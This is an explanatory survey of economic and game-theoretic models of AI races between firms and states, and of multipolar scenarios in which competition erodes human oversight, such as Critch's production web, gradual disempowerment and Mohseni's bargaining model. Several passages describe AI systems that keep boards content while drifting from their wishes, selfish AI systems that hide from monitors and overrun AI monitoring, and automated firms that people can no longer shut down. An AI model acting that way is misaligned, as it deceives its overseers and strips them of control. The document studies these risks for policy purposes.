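Suppose two teams know each other's capability and one leads by D, which Armstrong and colleagues write as Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by setting its own safety below s − D. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of less than s − D, so winning is worth less than that to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

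s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ D/e.

If D is smaller than e, the leader's safety can be at most D/e. If it were any more careful, the other team would gain by taking less care and overtaking it. If D is at least as large as e, the leader can be completely safe.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. The second team's expected payoff is 0.2 if it lets the leader win, and it could get no more by overtaking. If enmity is 1, the leader's safety drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the same lead is enough for complete safety.

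If both teams took every precaution, the leader would still be 0.2 ahead and win. At an enmity of 0.5, this would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the second team's from 0.2 to 0.5, so both would gain from an enforceable safety agreement. At an enmity of 1, however, the second team gets nothing from the leader's success, so it would gain nothing from such an agreement. The race is then no longer negative-sum in the strict sense, although outsiders would still want it to stop.

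### Rivals who know how close they are

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. Capabilities in their model vary at random between 0 and μ, so a large μ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. Suppose first that no team knows even its own capability. If there are n equally careful teams, each wins with probability 1/n. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth es. But the team also accepts an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when es/μ = 1/n, which gives

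s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

The table uses this formula and the corresponding ones for better-informed teams, with μ set at 2. The strongest possible team is therefore two points ahead of the weakest, while a team that drops all its precautions gains one point.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
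| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in all of these examples, but it can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. If skill matters a great deal, this effect dominates. With μ at 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

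In this model, knowing who is ahead has two opposing effects. A team that learns it is far behind can stop trying to catch up, which makes the race safer. But when two teams learn they are nearly level, both cut corners. The second effect is stronger in the table. The first can be stronger when both μ and enmity are low, but teams are always safest when nobody knows anything about capabilities.

These results assume that the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Each state's chance of winning depends on the gap between their scores multiplied by m, which measures how decisive a lead is, much like the exponent r in Tullock's contest. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20. As m grows without limit,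 the model approaches the one in "Racing to the Precipice".

In the paper's main example, where enmity is 0.9, open knowledge of both sides' capabilities makes the race safer as long as m is below about 6. Luck then matters enough that cutting corners gains closely matched rivals little, so they become more careful. A state that knows only that its own capability is low has less reason to change, since it still expects to be behind. The claim that knowing who is ahead calms a race may well be true on average, but when m is above 6 and a small lead nearly settles the outcome, open knowledge makes the race more dangerous.

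Nobody knows how decisive small leads are in AI development. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that small leads become more decisive as researchers become more certain how to build a technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and American spending on it grew enormously.

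States can also be wrong about each other. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile production, apparently hoping that the United States would stop competing. American officials feared that they were far behind and built missiles faster. When they learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their model, so it doesn't test the model, but it shows how a false claim to be ahead can speed up a race.

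They also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. Developers test many systems before anyone wins, and a loser's test can go wrong too. Suppose the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, enmity is 0.9, and neither state knows its own capability. A state that would have chosen less than complete safety under the old assumption now chooses only 55% as much, because part of the benefit of its care goes to its rival and its rival's carelessness can spoil its own success.

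*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can wait and learn more about a technology before using it. When enmity is moderate, or the trailing state is too far behind to have much chance of winning, that state avoids risky technology unless it catches up. In these cases a close race is more dangerous, as in the other models. But a capable state slightly behind a bitter enemy may gamble on an unsafe version because it expects to lose otherwise. Catching up gives it less reason to gamble, so the risk falls.

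Safety research can also increase the total risk in this model. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and both states consider it too dangerous to use. Research then cuts the chance to 10%, and one state decides to use it, which raises the total risk from zero to 10%. Once the technology is safe enough that states would use it anyway, further improvements reduce the risk. The possible increase is a reason to pair safety research with limits on use, though the model doesn't show how often it would occur with AI.

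### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), by economists at the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt University, presents a newer model in which the number of competitors is central. Firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of what the economists call doom but slows the firm down.

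If more firms share the same total industry resources, they put a larger fraction into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

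Suppose two firms are already racing to build AGI, with a 50% chance of a disaster that would cost every firm 150. Safe AGI would be worth 100 to whichever firm built it. A third firm that stays out expects to lose 75. If it joins, the chance of disaster rises to 55%, which raises its expected loss from disaster to 82.5. But it also gains a one-in-three chance of winning if there is no disaster, which is worth 15 on average. Joining therefore reduces its overall expected loss from 75 to 67.5. Its entry also raises each original firm's expected loss from 50 to 67.5. If all three stopped, none of them would lose anything.

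*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", where competition drives firms to invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose value. In that model, the firm that comes second has no control over AGI, so firms prefer even a small chance of controlling it by coming first. The argument is weaker if the second firm can still influence what happens, for example through the law or because it has a nearly equal system.

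Adding competitors doesn't make matters worse in every model. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), one of the three economists who wrote the Chicago paper, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. Whether governments should want fewer AI companies therefore depends on how they compete, which the models alone can't establish.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare four kinds of policy, each of which can help in some circumstances. Consolidation reduces the number of firms, which eases the pressure to put resources into speed. Limits on resources such as computing power always delay AGI, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, a limit can raise the risk of doom, because each firm would use part of any extra resources to become safer. When there are many, extra resources raise that risk,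 so a limit reduces it.

The third policy is to help firms commit to developing AI more slowly and safely. If a firm's commitment is credible, its rivals slow down too, and all of them may gain. The last policy is a public AI project that puts safety before speed. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. It would still be another competitor, so it would have to keep putting safety first even if it fell behind.

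Liability is another possible restraint. In reply to the usual objection that nobody can collect damages after an extinction, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that smaller disasters and extinction would stem from the same failure to control AI. A firm that can't estimate how much it might owe for a smaller disaster has reason to delay an uncertified system, and the delay reduces both risks. This would work only if courts could make firms pay for the smaller disasters.

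### How worried experts are

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. The experts answered in three rounds in late 2025, and between rounds they could read one another's reasons and change their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states rush out AI systems for economic or strategic advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe ones.

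If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts expected competitive dynamics to do as much harm as any other risk on the list, with an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, the same as AI with dangerous capabilities. On average, they put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). With practical safeguards, that estimate fell to between 5% and 10%, while the estimates for dangerous capabilities and AI-enabled weapons stayed above 10%.

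The experts seem to think competition is easier to make safe than some other sources of harm. But these are opinions about something that hasn't happened, and the study defines a catastrophe broadly, counting a financial loss of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths. The categories also overlap. If a company rushed out a system that then helped someone build a weapon, the harm could count under three of them. The 16.6% therefore doesn't measure how much risk would disappear if the race ended.

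### When danger slows a race

A shared danger can also give rivals a reason for restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm can change its speed of development at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster becomes possible only once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. It could then happen at any time, and it would end both firms' profits.

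A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is a constant λ per unit of time whenever capability is ahead of safety. If two equally advanced firms race, their profits grow at α − β, but if both keep pace with safety research, their profits grow at only g(α − β). Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth but brings a risk λ of losing everything, so both firms prefer to slow down together if λ is larger than the added growth.

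If a firm's rival will race whatever the firm does, the firm gives up more growth by slowing down, (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress keeps reducing the firm's profit. The firm will slow down alone, even temporarily, only if λ exceeds (1 − g)α.

Suppose g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1. If λ is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a slowdown. If λ is above 1, the danger is great enough that unconditional racing is not an equilibrium. Between these values, both racing and a joint slowdown are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. If λ is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3, as in an example Fudenberg and Koh use, a joint slowdown is worth 0.40 to each firm per unit of current profit and racing is worth 0.34, but neither firm can get the higher amount by slowing down alone.

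The firms in this model ignore harm to the public. A risk below 0.5 does not slow them, but it could be far more than the public would accept. Firms that cared about that harm would find it easier to hold back. Faster safety research also helps, because it reduces the growth a firm gives up by waiting.

Secrecy makes a slowdown harder to sustain. AI companies use some models internally before they release them, so a firm could break an agreement for some time before its rival found out. In the example with λ at 0.9, a firm gets 0.40 from keeping its word. If it cheats, it gets 0.38 when its rival finds out after 0.3 units of time, and 0.41 when discovery takes a full unit. The units are arbitrary, so the example can't show how many months of secrecy would make cheating worthwhile.

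Armstrong and colleagues found instead that ignorance is safest, but they assume that teams choose a level of safety once, so information can only tell them how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms can react to each other, so information about a rival's internal models lets them respond when that rival speeds up. Secrecy about capabilities may therefore be safer when firms have no agreement, while openness becomes valuable once they are trying to keep one.

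### Calls to slow down in 2026

Leaders of AI companies have said publicly that they would welcome a joint slowdown. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for such a slowdown.

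AI companies' behaviour roughly fits the models, in which a firm that would gain from a joint slowdown but lose by slowing alone has good reason to call for common rules while it continues to race. Company leaders have issued warnings for years, and in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, 2026). Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that firms may support regulation because shared limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

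But a firm that wanted protection from new competitors might call for the same rules. Critics of Amodei's proposal warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The endorsements aren't enough to determine which motive the companies have, and they may have both. A better test would be whether they support rules that burden them more than they burden smaller rivals.

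A company loses little by saying it favours a slowdown. Rivals learn more from a promise if the company would lose money by keeping it, for example by holding back a finished model that customers want. A company gives up less by promising to slow down only if named rivals do the same, and this conditional promise could still change their behaviour. It needs a definition of slowing down that outsiders can check, or each company can claim that the others moved first. To enforce any promise, someone must be able to see the companies' internal models and penalise a company that breaks its word.

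The open letter asked for help developing the necessary tools, which suggests that its signatories didn't think those tools were ready. Inspections of companies' internal models would be one such tool, because they would shorten the time a company could cheat undetected. But inspections alone couldn't stop a company that was willing to be caught. The company would also have to expect a penalty, or a response from its rivals, that outweighed the gain from cheating.

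A company that left the race wouldn't end it. The company would give up its chance at the prize and still be exposed to any disaster the others caused. The prize is a system that nobody has yet, so the race doesn't arise from dependence on AI. If all developers agreed to delay more capable systems, people could keep using the ones they already rely on.

### Rivalry between states

Even if American companies agreed to slow down, Chinese developers might not, and one government can't easily bind another's companies. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the rivalry between states as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both held back. In this model, a country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If precautions slow its progress, a country that takes them alone becomes less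 secure.

That result depends on measuring security without counting a shared disaster. The paper's reason is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while the danger from misaligned AI is more distant. Some governments may well think this way. But a government that expected to lose control of its AI soon would have to count that risk too, and its best choice could change.

Roussel and colleagues include the shared disaster in a model of two states that each race or pause. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe for a state that races and none for one that pauses. A simplified version shows why the severity of a catastrophe matters so much. In it, the states are equally capable, and one that races always beats one that pauses. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. The table gives a state's expected payoff when the harm it would suffer from a catastrophe is 1, equal to the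 value of winning, and when that harm is 4.

| What the two states do | Payoff if a catastrophe costs 1 | Payoff if a catastrophe costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and the other pauses | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| It pauses and the other races | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 |

At a cost of 1, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 4, each state does better by doing what it expects its rival to do, whether that is pausing or racing. The states then keep racing because they are unsure what the other will do, not because they want to exploit each other's restraint. The change from the first situation to the second happens at a cost of about 2.3.

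In the full model, Roussel and colleagues also find conditions in which both states would pause without needing to trust each other, and others in which the leader pauses while the state behind races to overtake it. They find that states have more reason to pause when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when it is uncertain whether superintelligence can be built. An agreement to share the benefits of AI could therefore encourage them to pause by reducing both what a state loses if its rival builds superintelligence first and what it gains from being first.

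Roussel and colleagues argue that an agreed halt is becoming more realistic because more people see advanced AI as dangerous. They cite open letters and a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Letters and polls are weak evidence of how governments weigh a catastrophe against falling behind a rival. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. They estimated the 15% risk from surveys of researchers, and a lower figure would make racing more attractive.

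Racing may also make an agreement harder to reach. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an all-out race would leave less time to learn how to control superintelligence, draw money away from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research. Even with an agreement, trust might not last. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the race slows during development when rivals check each other's research, but the final stage, when one side may be about to break out and win, becomes less stable.

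### The case for racing

The strongest argument for racing is that somebody will build very powerful AI anyway, so the builder should be the most careful developer or the least oppressive state. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, dismissed the hope of a safety treaty between the United States and China as fanciful, in a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes. After a public call for a ban on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that an American halt would give China a large advantage. It noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to develop superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

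Racing can be the safer choice for a careful developer with a less careful rival. Suppose the careful developer's AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance. If the careful developer takes its time, it wins one race in four, and the overall chance of a safe outcome is 57.5%. If it hurries, its AI's chance of being safe drops to 70%, but it wins three races in four, and the overall chance rises to 65%.

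But this assumes that the rival doesn't react. If the rival cuts its safety to 30% and catches up enough to win half the time, the overall chance of a safe outcome falls to 50%, lower than if the careful developer had taken its time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, among other things, that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that people may overestimate what the winner gains. The argument for a safer leader also applies only if the developer using it really is the safest, which is true of at most one developer even if all of them believe their rivals are more dangerous.

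In "Racing to the Precipice", a large lead lets the leader take every precaution, so a safer developer might reduce the risk by building a lead early and then using it to make time for safety. This works only if the leader slows down when the danger rises, and a leader that has promised investors or voters to win may not. A rival that can't tell the leader has slowed down may keep skipping precautions.

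Delay also does harm, because advanced AI could bring medical and scientific advances, and some people who would have benefited will die if it comes later. Suppose that with a year's delay, society would lose 1% of everything that advanced AI will ever bring. The delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing all those benefits by more than one percentage point. If a disaster would also destroy what people already have, an even smaller reduction would be enough. Someone who thinks waiting would hardly reduce the risk should prefer to go ahead, and so should someone who expects a less careful rival to use the year to take the lead.

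Much of the case for racing therefore depends on how close the rival is and how it would respond, and governments can misjudge both. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would build one first. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

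## Automated firms that no single owner can slow down

Competition among users of a capable AI system may lead them to control it less closely. A firm that lets AI run its business can act faster than one whose managers approve every decision, so its rivals have a reason to hand over more decisions too. Several researchers fear that this could produce an economy that no longer serves people and that nobody can switch off. No such economy exists, so the evidence consists of scenarios, mathematical models and comparisons with history.

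### The production web

The best-known scenario is the "production web", which Critch (2021) describes in several versions in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It begins when technology companies sell software that studies a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff and even settle quarrels, so firms use it to replace managers and sometimes chief executives. Firms that keep human managers fall behind.

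The most automated firms make deals fastest, so they trade more and more with one another. Those in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing can soon supply one another with everything they need. They replace their remaining workers and stop using banks, which are too slow for them, so regulators lose the records that would show what the firms are doing. People get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the firms harm anyone.

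Eventually even the firms' boards can't tell whether the firms still serve people or merely keep them content. By the time the answer becomes clear, people rely on the firms for their basic needs and can't stop them. The firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until humans die out.

Every version ends the same way. In a second version, firms automate engineering before management, and in a third, banks automate themselves to keep the firms' business. Countries with strict rules then loosen them or fall behind countries with lax ones. In the fastest version, automated organisations are covering the Earth with factories early in the second year.

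Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends towards the same outcome whichever actors carry out its steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If the person in front drops back, someone else leads, and anyone who stops to look in a window soon catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than one person to skip dinner. Similarly, shutting down one automated firm would not stop the production web, because a competitor would take over its customers. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure on firms and find ways for them to cooperate, as well as make each AI system safer.

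The different versions illustrate the idea but aren't evidence for it, because Critch wrote the same ending for all of them. He also acknowledges that competition has sometimes raised safety standards.

### Whether a loyal AI would take part

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, challenged the story in the comments on the post. He argued that a firm whose AI was loyal to its shareholders would also automate, trade and grow as fast as it could, but for the shareholders' benefit. If they were running short of food or air, it would work as hard to secure those as it had to build factories. An AI chief executive that saw disaster coming could tell the board. Christiano asked at what point such a firm would act against its owners, and concluded that the AI systems in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense.

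Critch answered that the boards would give up control. At first the AI executive consults its board regularly. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the AI to stop consulting it, even if the AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all firms keep the meetings, but a firm that kept them alone would fall behind its competitors.

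For example, suppose two firms share a market worth £100 million a year in profit. Each holds regular reviews of its AI's decisions, and each makes £50 million. If one firm stops its reviews, it moves faster and takes £70 million of the profit, but mistakes that the reviews would have caught cost it £15 million. It keeps £55 million and its rival makes £30 million. If the rival stops its reviews too, they split the market evenly again and each keeps £35 million. Each AI that recommends ending the reviews gives its owner correct advice, yet both owners end up £15 million worse off.

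Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board wants is a textbook case of misalignment. This is partly a dispute about words, but the two also disagree about how much a firm loses by looking after its owners' interests. Christiano thought the cost was tiny. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of their income and a more generous one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, then by the time the economy is 10,000 times larger, the generous owner's share of it has fallen by only about 30%. (Christiano's own rough figure was a half.)

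Supervision could hold a firm back much more than that. If it reduces a firm's yearly growth from 20% to 19%, then after 20 years the firm is still 85% as large as an unsupervised rival that started at the same size. If it reduces growth to 10%, the firm is only 18% as large. Critch's argument therefore depends on whether people can check an AI's work without slowing the firm much as that work becomes faster and more complex, which nobody yet knows.

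### What remains of the story if every AI is loyal

Most of the early steps still follow if every AI does what its owner wants. Firms automate because it is profitable, automated firms trade with whoever responds fastest, slower firms lose business, and boards cut back on supervision. But the economy ends up giving its owners nothing only if the AI systems have stopped serving them, perhaps because the owners stopped checking. Competition can create the misalignment that Christiano finds in the story, much as developers racing each other may release systems they haven't tested enough.

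Loyal AI can also damage resources that everyone shares. Suppose 1,000 firms draw on the same river. Producing one more unit earns a firm's owner £10 but does £20 of damage to the water supply, and all 1,000 owners bear that damage equally. The owner's share is 2p, so every AI recommends producing the unit. If all the firms do so, each owner gains £10 and suffers £20 of damage.

The owners would all gain from a limit, and their AI systems could help them negotiate one. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought that governments would step in well before people died out. By his figures, the United States, its main allies and China accounted for about two fifths of the world economy and a larger share of the AI and computing industries. These powers already regulate companies over much smaller dangers, and loyal AI advisers would warn their leaders that they would die too.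 Critch was less confident. His personal estimates in 2021 were a 10% or greater chance this century that rival cultures would lose control of AI by competing with each other, until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller failure among AI systems that each serve their user. In its imagined example, AI booking services reserve restaurant tables that their users may not want, restaurants respond by overbooking, and people go without dinner while tables stand empty. If 100 parties want 100 tables and each booking service reserves two tables per party, only 50 parties get a booking and 50 tables go unused. The empty tables are waste because a charge for unused bookings would prevent most of them.

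They trace such failures to the way developers train AI, usually against data and tests that do not react to it. Once a system is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems change their behaviour in response. Better performance in training helps the system in use by letting it exploit existing patterns more fully, but it also gives others more reason to change those patterns. Trivedi and colleagues prove that if these reactions harm the system and are strong enough, further training makes it perform worse in practice. The proof assumes harmful reactions, so it shows that the problem can arise but not how common it is.

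Trivedi and colleagues point out that the same people with the same incentives can often settle into any of several stable patterns of behaviour, some much better than others. A powerful new system can tip them from a good pattern into a bad one even if it never disobeys its user. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that competition may not weed out uncooperative AI in the way some people expect, because it rewards cooperation mainly when the same identifiable parties deal with each other repeatedly, and AI systems can often act anonymously or through intermediaries.

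### Institutions that no longer need people

Loyal AI serves whoever controls it, but that doesn't settle what happens to everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people partly because voters and customers can influence them directly, and partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law without being forced to.

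This need limits how badly even a dictatorship can treat people, because soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. It also helps explain why states extended schooling and political rights, since they wanted skilled workers and motivated armies. If AI did most of the work, a government could collect taxes from AI companies and rely on machines for its police and army. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

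They expect competition to push firms and governments in this direction. A company that insists that people make its decisions may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in its army or administration may fear falling behind its rivals. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that mostly don't apply to AI. And once people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer train for it, which makes firms more likely to use AI.

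Efforts to correct one institution may weaken another. Suppose AI replaces most paid work and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. People then rely for their income on a government that no longer needs their taxes, and the companies can spend some of their profits lobbying to reduce that income. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but have little say over what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford basic necessities. Either could happen even if each AI system follows its instructions.

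Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only the forces that make the problem worse and leaves out strikes, political movements and other resistance, which have often changed how societies use new technology. Jedlička expects major social conflict over AI, possibly before the most capable systems arrive, because people will react to what they think is coming.

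Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mainly to explain why it might fail. Jedlička is right that they don't show that the forces they describe would overcome it. But his argument rests on historical comparisons, and earlier technologies didn't threaten to replace the striking workers, the police and the army at once. Resistance is likely to be most effective while employers and governments still need people.

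The comparison with oil states also has exceptions, such as Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one. Institutions that people build while they have power may therefore survive after those people lose some of it. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures that show little sign of the process, with labour's share of American income remarkably stable. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major business decisions that AI makes, which could reveal a shift earlier.

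### How much bargaining power people would keep

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, turns a similar argument into a bargaining model in which people and a population of AI systems divide one unit of resources. Without human help, the AI systems would produce a fraction θ of what they produce with it. People need a share h to be as well off as they were before AI, and a share m to keep human labour and institutions working.

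AI systems that don't care about people will pay at most what human help adds to their output, which is 1 − θ. Trade can therefore leave both sides better off only if

θ < 1 − max(h, m).

If h is 0.2 and m is 0.1, for example, trade can keep people as well off as before only while the AI systems would lose more than a fifth of their output without human help. Making the AI systems more productive doesn't change this condition if θ stays the same, because their output rises by the same proportion with and without that help.

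When several AI systems bid to work with people, competition raises the best offer people get, but only to 1 − θ of all resources. That is half when θ is 0.5 but a tenth when θ is 0.9, which is less than the fifth people need. When θ reaches 1, the offer is zero, however many systems bid.

If several groups of people can supply the same labour or materials, the AI systems can make them undercut one another until each group gets only what it would have had with no deal. People keep their bargaining power only if they jointly control something the AI systems can't get elsewhere. A small group that controls the supply of computer chips could therefore do well while most people did badly.

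Mohseni also models selection among AI systems that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose caring systems leave 20% of their resources to people and selfish systems leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take 60% of their resources, selfish systems lose 30% on average, so caring systems keep more and are not displaced. If selfish systems learn to hide and monitors catch only 30% of them, their average loss falls to 18% and they spread. This would be value erosion, because the systems that leave resources to people would gradually disappear.

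Using AI systems as monitors adds a further danger, because fewer monitors do their job as selfish systems become more common. Starting from the case in which monitors catch half, selfish systems take over once they exceed a third of the population.

The model assumes AI systems have goals of their own, but it can also describe AI that only follows orders. In that case, the other party in the bargain is the people who control the AI, and the outcome depends on how much they care about everyone else. Owners who need neither workers nor customers could let everyone else's share fall, even if their AI systems obeyed them perfectly.

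Mohseni assumes without proof that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable, but new kinds of work for people could keep appearing. If AI systems didn't want anything that people have, people could go on living as before. In the model, people lose out only if the AI systems take resources from them, for example by bidding up the price of land or energy. Laws could prevent this, but only if whoever enforces them can still impose serious consequences on the owners or their AI systems, or cares enough to protect everyone else.

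### When stopping becomes costly

In the production web, society comes to depend on AI quite late, when people can no longer get food, power and other essentials without the automated firms. By then, competition has driven out slower firms and led the rest to replace their human managers, and boards have given up much of their supervision. Each firm's fear of losing business to the others was enough to cause these changes, even before society depended on AI.

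In a hypothetical country, ten companies distribute the food. All ten recently switched to AI planning, which cuts their costs, but they still employ people who know how to plan deliveries. If only one company went back to human planning, it would have to raise its prices and would lose its customers. If all ten went back together, none would lose customers to the others, and food would return to its old price, costing the country, say, £2 billion more a year. If AI planning does £5 billion of harm a year in other ways, the country would gain £3 billion a year by going back to human planning.

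Ten years later, the human planners have retired and suppliers accept orders only from other machines. A company that left on its own would still be ruined. Stopping together would have been cheap at first, but it would now cause months of food shortages while the ten companies trained new staff, at a cost of perhaps £50 billion. At £3 billion a year, the country would need almost 17 years to recover that, and few governments facing an election would try.

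This kind of dependence can build up without anyone choosing it. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which people who often used satellite navigation formed weaker mental maps. They also warn that radiologists who rely on AI could lose the skill to catch its mistakes, and that trainees might never acquire it. People may come to depend more on automated firms even as those firms need them less, so they lose bargaining power just as stopping the firms becomes harder.

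In the version of the production web with automated banks, some people ask their governments to shut the firms down. The governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the firms and the people who depend on them to survive. Loyal AI doesn't remove this difficulty, since an AI that serves a food company's owners might advise them to oppose a shutdown, and customers who need the food would have reason to oppose it too.

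A country could pay in advance to keep the option of stopping. If a reserve team of human planners cost each food company £20 million a year, keeping one at all ten would cost £200 million a year, far less than £50 billion. But a company that did this voluntarily would pay the full cost while others got most of the benefit, so its AI would probably advise against it. A legal requirement would impose the same cost on all ten, though foreign competitors without such a rule could still undercut them. Regular drills in which the companies ran deliveries without AI for a few days would show whether the country could still stop.

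Mohseni's model gives another reason to act early. People who expect a worse bargain later may stop the development of AI that is more independent while they still can, even if both sides would have gained from continuing. A promise to share the later gains could avoid that loss, but only if people could still enforce it once they had less bargaining power. They would therefore have to set up a way to enforce it while employers, governments and AI owners still needed them.

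## An economy of digital workers that can be copied

Training an accountant takes years, so firms have to pay more when there aren't enough accountants. If an AI system could do an accountant's work, any firm could copy it in minutes. An economy of such workers might become enormously productive while pay fell to the cost of running a machine. Some writers fear that it would also lose leisure, play and perhaps consciousness if workers without them were cheaper. No such economy exists, so the arguments rest on economic models and comparisons with evolution.

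### Machines that help workers, then replace them

Machines have mostly raised wages so far. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), by the economist Robin Hanson, uses a model to show why machines could later lower wages. The model has many kinds of jobs, and doing one job better makes the others more valuable. If a computer keeps a builder's accounts, the builder has time for more work and can use another bricklayer. The computer *complements* the bricklayer but *substitutes* for the bookkeeper.

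While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and most people work in jobs that computers make more valuable. As computers get cheaper, they take over more jobs and leave people with fewer to move to. The change could come quickly. In one of Hanson's examples, machines go from doing a quarter of all kinds of jobs to doing three quarters in four years.

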